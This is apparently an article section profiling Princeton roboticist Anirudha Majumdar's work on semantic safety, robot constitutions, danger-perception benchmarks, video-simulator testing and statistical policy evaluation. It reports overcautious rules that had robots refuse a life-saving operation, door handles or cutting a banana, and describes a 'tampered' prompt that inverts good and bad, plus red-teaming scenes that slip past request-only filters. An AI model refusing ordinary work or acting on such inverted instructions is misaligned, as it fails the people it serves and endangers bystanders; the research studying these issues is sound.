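The affiliation also appears on papers from 2025. In 2026, Princeton Engineering named Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Toyota Research among the organizations he works with, but gave no job title. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, from September 2026, lists only his Princeton affiliation. These sources don't establish when the post began or whether he still holds it.

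### Semantic safety and robot constitutions

Majumdar's earlier work was mostly about physical safety, which means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of dangerous physical states, such as a drone hitting a tree. *Semantic safety* means respecting common-sense limits that depend on what things are and what is happening around them. A robot could place a soft toy on a hot stove without bumping into anything, but the toy would catch fire. Serving peanuts is fine unless the guest is allergic to them. Nobody can list every such constraint in advance, and Sinha and colleagues note that even defining a state space that captures both the physical scene and its meaning is extremely hard. They treat the two kinds of safety as ends of a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, danger depends more on context, and the harm tends to come longer after the mistake.

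*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) studies *robot constitutions*, which are one way to give a robot common sense. They are lists of rules in ordinary language that go at the start of a model's prompt. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are a famous fictional example. Sermanet and colleagues wanted to derive rules from everyday situations. All five authors listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation.

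They started with images of ordinary homes and offices, filmed by robots and by people wearing cameras. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. For each scene, Gemini then wrote a context, good and bad instructions, and rules to prevent the bad ones. The context matters because using the chainsaw on a table leg might be right for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

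To improve a rule, an LLM generates a situation where the rule gives the wrong result, then amends the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot surgeon might refuse a life-saving operation. The amended law requires it to minimize harm.

The same process produced a set of test questions, the ASIMOV benchmark, which also draws on injury reports from American emergency departments. The model has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with people. In a second version of the test, the prompt tells the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution, to imitate a model that someone has tampered with. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, including these:

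| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal | Tampered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal conditions, the constitutions helped less than the top average of 84.3% suggests. The best one in the table added only about four percentage points, and the three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. The gain was much larger for the tampered model, but that comparison is somewhat unfair. Without a constitution, the model had to judge what was desirable, which the prompt had just reversed, whereas with one it only had to check the instruction against written rules.

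The best constitution also runs to about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel, so processing all of it before each decision would slow a robot down. The 32-rule version is 24 times shorter and scores almost as well. Amending a constitution doesn't always help. The average for Asimov's laws fell from 75.1% to 67.7% after ten rounds.

Some of the rules were too strict. One barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. In a live demonstration over video, the model classified a banana as fragile and objected to cutting it. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend any single constitution and want people to review and edit the rules for each workplace. In a hospital, for instance, robots may need to work close to people, while in a factory it may be better for them to stop whenever someone approaches.

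### Can models recognize physical danger?

A robot also has to detect danger as it develops and account for its own physical limits. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities with ASIMOV-2.0, a new version of the benchmark. Majumdar was one of eight authors and listed both affiliations. The benchmark has 319 written scenarios based on injury reports, 287 generated videos of scenes that may turn dangerous, and 164 images paired with a physical constraint. In one of these, the robot can lift 10 kg with each arm and nothing over 20 kg, and the model has to point to the objects the robot can safely pick up.

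The largest models of September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging the effect of an action, where the best score was 74%. Their accuracy also fell when they had to recognize risks in video, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment when an injury could be prevented to within half a second in 56% of the videos.

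Models did even worse on the physical constraints, pointing to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of the images. Many errors involved the shape and type of the robot's gripper, perhaps because training data contains little about what a particular gripper can hold.

Letting the models reason for longer generally reduced these violations. Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini Robotics model on 200 more examples, with reasoning that listed every object in the image and checked each one against the constraint. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of any tested, and its reasoning was half as long. But the training examples came from the same process as the test images, so the result is only limited evidence that the model would do as well in a real kitchen. Majumdar also worked with a large team on the Gemini Robotics 1.5 report, which covers the wider family of models.

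In a separate 2025 study, Mei, Majumdar and four others found that models can become more overconfident in wrong answers when they reason more deeply. If KnowNo used such a model as its planner, its guarantee would still hold after recalibration, but the robot might have to ask for more help.

### Testing robots in generated video

A model that answers safety questions correctly might still control a robot badly, and testing it on a real robot can be dangerous. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues tried running the tests inside generated video instead. Majumdar was one of the 22 authors, who are listed alphabetically.

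They adapted Veo 2, Google's video generator, by training it on recordings of robots. The adapted model takes images from the robot's four cameras and a sequence of planned movements, and generates video of what would happen next. The policy chooses its next movements from the generated images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. Human reviewers watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

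To check the simulator, Choromanski and colleagues ran more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks, such as putting grapes in a box. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. This makes it more useful for choosing between policies than for estimating how often one will fail.

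They also tested generalization by using an image editor to change the background or add distracting toys or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble, new backgrounds less, and distracting toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, it could easily be partly luck. The videos also helped explain some failures. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana.

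Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator for *red teaming*, deliberately looking for situations where a system behaves badly. They generated scenes where the danger depends on how the robot carries out a reasonable request, so a filter that checks only the request wouldn't catch it. In one video, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. When they recreated these scenes with real props, the robot made the same mistakes.

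This shows that the simulator can find real hazards, but not how many it misses. Choromanski and colleagues report that it still has difficulty simulating contact between objects, especially small ones, and that objects sometimes appear from nowhere. Eight seconds is also too short to show many household dangers. A robot might put a blanket on a heater in that time, but the video would end before the blanket caught fire.

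## The lab's people, awards and current work

While Google DeepMind tried out robot tests in generated video, Majumdar's lab at Princeton worked on the statistical question of how many trials on real robots it takes to show that one policy is better than another. David Snyder and Apurva Badithela have led much of this work. They are among the many students and postdocs who have written papers with Majumdar since he came to Princeton.

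### Students and postdocs

Allen Ren, the lead author of KnowNo, won the Porter Ogden Jacobus Fellowship, Princeton's highest honour for graduate students, according to NVIDIA's *Allen Ren*. By 2026, Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot policies, listed him on its team. Anushri Dixit, who worked on KnowNo as a postdoc, had earlier planned the movements of search-and-rescue robots in a competition held underground by DARPA, the US military's research agency. She became an assistant professor in July 2024, according to the UCLA Samueli School of Engineering.

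Two other members went to the same autonomous vehicle research group at NVIDIA. Sushant Veer is a research scientist there, according to NVIDIA's page *Sushant Veer*. Alec Farid, who led the work on detecting distribution shifts, interned there as a doctoral student, according to his company profile, *Alec Farid*.

Snyder wrote on his personal page, *About Me*, that he was in the final year of a PhD under Majumdar. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) lists his affiliation as the University of Pennsylvania. Badithela came to Princeton from Caltech and was still at Princeton in October 2026, when *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) appeared. The current doctoral students include Tenny Yin, who names Majumdar as adviser, and Zhiting Mei, whose *CV* gives a start date of 2022.

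| Person | Role at Princeton | Research with Majumdar | Latest documented post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Ren | PhD student | Imitation learning, KnowNo | Physical Intelligence |
| David Snyder | PhD student | Predicting failures, comparing policies | University of Pennsylvania |
| Alec Farid | PhD student | Detecting distribution shifts | Intern at NVIDIA (as a student) |
| Sushant Veer | Postdoc | PAC-Bayes bounds for learned policies | Research scientist, NVIDIA |
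| Anushri Dixit | Postdoc | KnowNo, safe navigation | Assistant professor, UCLA |
| Apurva Badithela | Postdoc | Testing and ranking policies | Postdoc, Princeton |
| Zhiting Mei | PhD student | Limits of sensors, uncertainty in LLMs | PhD student, Princeton |
| Tenny Yin | PhD student | Video models for testing robots | PhD student, Princeton |

Mei, Dixit, Majumdar and five others also developed statistical safety guarantees for robots that find obstacles with their own sensors, a problem Majumdar left open in his doctoral thesis. Princeton University lists the journal version of their paper under May 2026.

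### Collaborators

Sumeet Singh worked with Majumdar and Marco Pavone at Stanford on the driving game and a motion planner. Singh later moved to Google DeepMind and co-authored KnowNo with Majumdar.

The Toyota Research Institute (TRI), the carmaker's robotics and AI laboratory, has been another regular partner. Ren spent part of his doctorate there and wrote two papers with Majumdar, Hongkai Dai and Benjamin Burchfiel. One adapts a simulator to the task a robot has to learn, and the other uses trial and error to improve policies learned from demonstrations. Masha Itkina and Haruki Nishimura of TRI co-wrote the lab's work on comparing policies, as did George Pappas and Nikolai Matni of the University of Pennsylvania. Itkina also worked with Ren, Majumdar and Stanford's Dorsa Sadigh on robots that explore a building until they are confident enough to answer a question about it.

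At Princeton, Majumdar and Jaime Fisac combined generalization guarantees with a "shield" that overrides a learning robot's unsafe actions. With Karthik Narasimhan, a specialist in language processing, the lab used language to help robots learn more quickly to handle tools. Marcus Hultmark contributed to FlowDrone, which measures the wind with hot-wire sensors, unlike the lab's earlier drone, which could not sense gusts. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded a related project on airflow sensors from 2021 to 2024.

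### Promotion, prizes and grants

Majumdar was an assistant professor when he received a Sloan Fellowship, according to Princeton Engineering's *Heide and Majumdar awarded 2023 Sloan Fellowships* (2023). By his Carnegie Mellon seminar in October 2024, he was an associate professor and associated faculty in computer science.

Many of his awards are research funding, while others are prizes for published papers. His National Science Foundation CAREER award is a grant worth up to $500,000 over five years, according to Princeton Engineering's *Seven engineering faculty members receive NSF CAREER awards* (2021). Princeton University's *NSF CAREER* dates the project from August 2021 to July 2026. Both Amazon awards supported research on handling objects, according to Amazon Science's *Anirudha Majumdar*.

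The Office of Naval Research (ONR) Young Investigator award is also a grant, typically worth $510,000 to $750,000 over three years for the 2022 recipients, according to Duffie (2022) in *Best and Brightest*. The year Majumdar received it is unconfirmed. He had an ONR grant from January 2023 to June 2026, recorded in Princeton University's *Robot Learning with Formal Guarantees on Out-of-Distribution Detection and Generalization*, but it's unclear whether this was the Young Investigator award.

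KnowNo is the only paper confirmed to have won one of the three paper prizes. Ren lists the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) prize under it. The *International Journal of Robotics Research* (IJRR) prize probably went to the paper on funnel libraries, and the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) prize probably went to a 2013 paper with Ahmadi and Tedrake on designing controllers with sums-of-squares programming. No official page confirms either.

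| Award and awarding body | Type | Year | Work | Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research Fellowship, Sloan Foundation | Fellowship, $75,000 over two years | 2023 | Research record and promise | Princeton Engineering |
| CAREER, National Science Foundation | Grant | 2021 | Guarantees for learned robot control | Princeton Engineering |
| Young Investigator, ONR | Grant | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Majumdar |
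| Amazon Research Award | Research funding | 2018 | Grasping unfamiliar objects | Amazon Science |
| Amazon Research Award | Research funding | 2019 | Manipulating objects with guarantees | Amazon Science |
| Google Faculty Research Award (twice) | Research funding | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Majumdar |
| Young Faculty Researcher, TRI | Research funding | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Majumdar |
| Best Conference Paper, ICRA | Prize | 2013 (unconfirmed) | Sums-of-squares control (unconfirmed) | Majumdar |
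| Paper of the Year, IJRR | Prize | Unconfirmed | Funnel libraries (unconfirmed) | Majumdar |
| Best Student Paper, CoRL | Prize | 2023 | KnowNo | Ren |
| Alfred Rheinstein Faculty Award, Princeton Engineering | Faculty award | 2023 or earlier | Unconfirmed | Princeton Engineering |
| Excellence in Teaching, Princeton Engineering | Prize | 2023 or earlier | Teaching | Princeton Engineering |

### Why a few dozen trials are not enough

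Suppose a change in training raises a robot's true success rate from 60% to 70%. If a lab tries the old and new policies 25 times each, the old one will do better in almost one in five comparisons, by luck. To detect the improvement four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false positive, the lab would need about 280 trials of each policy. But experiments with robot arms often stop at 10 to 60 trials, according to Snyder and colleagues, and many papers don't report whether the difference is statistically valid.

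Running 280 trials is wasteful if one policy is obviously better. But checking the results as they come in and stopping once the difference looks significant makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance for one. With ten evenly spaced checks of an ordinary 5% test, the false positive rate rises to about 19%.

*Sequential testing* uses rules that allow for these repeated checks. Snyder and colleagues' method, N-SCORE, works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the new policy is better. After each pair of trials, one with each policy, it updates the gambler's wealth, X:

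new X = old X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's score, and ξ is the size of the bet. All three lie between 0 and 1. If ξ is 0.5, a success for the new policy and a failure for the old one multiply X by 1.5. The reverse halves X, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The experimenter declares the new policy better if X reaches 20, which would take eight wins in a row at this bet size.

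If the new policy is no better, the bets are fair at best. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long she plays. The experimenter can therefore check X after every trial and stop whenever she likes, and her false positive rate will still be at most 5%. For a 1% rate, she would wait until X reached 100. N-SCORE also adjusts the bet size based on earlier results. The guarantee still holds as long as each bet is set before the result of that trial is known.

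This limits how often a useless change passes the test, but it doesn't mean that 95% of the changes that pass are real improvements. If a lab tries 100 changes and only two help, about five useless ones could also pass.

### How many trials it saves

When only successes and failures are counted, a robot that completes 90% of a task gets the same zero as one that never moves. N-SCORE can instead use partial credit, such as the share of subtasks completed.

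Snyder and colleagues tried this on existing data from a TRI study, which compared policies trained on many tasks before specializing with policies trained on a single task from the start. The study used five simulated tasks, with 200 trials per policy on each, and five real ones, with 50 trials per policy. The table shows how many trials each method would have used. If a method could not settle a comparison, the table counts the full number of trials. STEP is an earlier sequential test, also from Snyder, Majumdar and their collaborators, that handles only success or failure. WSR is a more general statistical method from outside the lab.

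| Method | Scoring | Simulated trials | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | Either | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP | Success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE | Success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE | Partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| WSR | Partial credit | 604 | 260 |

With partial credit, N-SCORE saved 70% of the simulated trials and 43% of the real ones. But much of the saving came from the partial credit itself, since WSR saved about as many trials in simulation and slightly more on the real robots. On a real apple-cutting task, for example, N-SCORE settled the comparison after 29 trials per policy with partial credit, while no method could settle it in 50 using only success or failure. The savings also depend on the original number of trials, and Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that 50 was arbitrary.

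Partial credit can also change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy always stops 80% of the way through a task, while another finishes half the time and otherwise completes 20%. The first has the higher average score, 0.8 against 0.6, but someone who needs the task finished would choose the second.

N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on data from RoboArena, a benchmark where people in many places test general-purpose policies and give them continuous scores. N-SCORE separated all four policies using 1,419 trials, while WSR could not separate two of them using 1,881.

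These guarantees assume that the trials are independent and take place under the same range of conditions. If an experimenter tests the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, for instance, a change in the light could determine which one performs better.

### Ranking many policies

A benchmark has to compare more than two policies, and the number of pairs grows quickly, with seven policies making 21 pairs. The standard approach, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any mistake in the whole ranking below 10% by giving each pair an equal share of that 10%. In the gambling picture, X would have to reach 210 for each pair instead of 10.

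AnyRank makes this less demanding by passing a pair's share of the error budget to other pairs once it has settled that comparison. It also chooses which policy to test next, to avoid running more trials for comparisons it has already settled. On RoboArena data for four policies, Badithela and colleagues needed about half as many trials as with the Bonferroni correction. The savings vary a lot, though. On synthetic data, AnyRank used 3,259 trials instead of 5,191 for ten policies, but only 8% fewer for five.

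RoboArena's leaderboard uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which scores competitors by how often people prefer one to another. It always produces a complete ranking, even if the evidence is weak. In the four-policy comparison, it placed PG-Diff above π₀-FAST, a policy from Physical Intelligence, but AnyRank put π₀-FAST ahead when it used all the data. With seven policies, the leaderboard method changed the order of the top five as the data grew from 2,450 to 5,106 trials. Even after all 5,106, the evidence was too weak for AnyRank to separate those five, whose average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46.

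### Adding imperfect simulators

Simulated trials are much easier to run than real ones, but a simulator's mistakes can make a bad policy look good. AnyRank uses simulation only to decide how to divide the error budget before any real trials. A poor simulator can therefore waste real trials without invalidating the guarantee. Badithela and colleagues tested this with a video model whose predictions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the real results for six of the policies. AnyRank needed about as many trials as it did without a simulator.

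A good simulator didn't help much either. On a towel-folding task, the correlation was 0.89, but the number of real trials fell only from 204 to 195. Most of AnyRank's savings therefore seem to come from how it reuses the error budget.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, a 2025 paper by Badithela, Snyder, Majumdar and four others, estimates one policy's real-world performance by combining many simulated trials with a few real ones. According to Badithela, it won the best paper award at a workshop on evaluation at that year's CoRL.

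The basic method uses the real trials to measure the simulator's error. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The lab recreates 50 of those scenes with a real robot, which succeeds wherever the simulated robot did and in five scenes where it failed, or 10% of the 50. Adding those 10 points to the simulator's 60% gives an estimate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The 50 real trials alone would give a margin of about 13 points. But if the simulated and real results were unrelated, this simple correction would have a margin of about 19 points, and the lab would do better to use only the real trials.

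### Princeton Robotics

In April 2026, Majumdar and Aimy Wissa became the first co-directors of Princeton Robotics. Wissa, also an associate professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering, builds flying and hopping robots with insect-like parts. Princeton's engineering school made robotics a strategic priority in 2014 and has since hired 11 core faculty in the field, according to Princeton Engineering. The school's two-storey robotics lab opened in 2021, with one space for flying drones and another furnished like a home.

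The directors want to build more links across campus, recruit faculty and students with a wider range of interests, and create shared labs and teaching spaces. Wissa calls the approach "humanity-driven robotics". Majumdar said they hope to work with researchers in psychology, architecture, biology and neuroscience. He had already sought funding for one such project. A CV by Lidard (2025) lists a proposal, led by Majumdar and Arash Adel of Princeton's architecture school, that requested $870,000 for research on AI-driven robots that build and maintain infrastructure.

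Princeton has recently added an undergraduate minor in robotics, and both directors argue that students need to prepare for robots that work among people as well as in labs and factories. Majumdar thinks universities should concentrate on long-term research, because "that's where academia shines". *AnyRank* still listed him at Princeton in October 2026.
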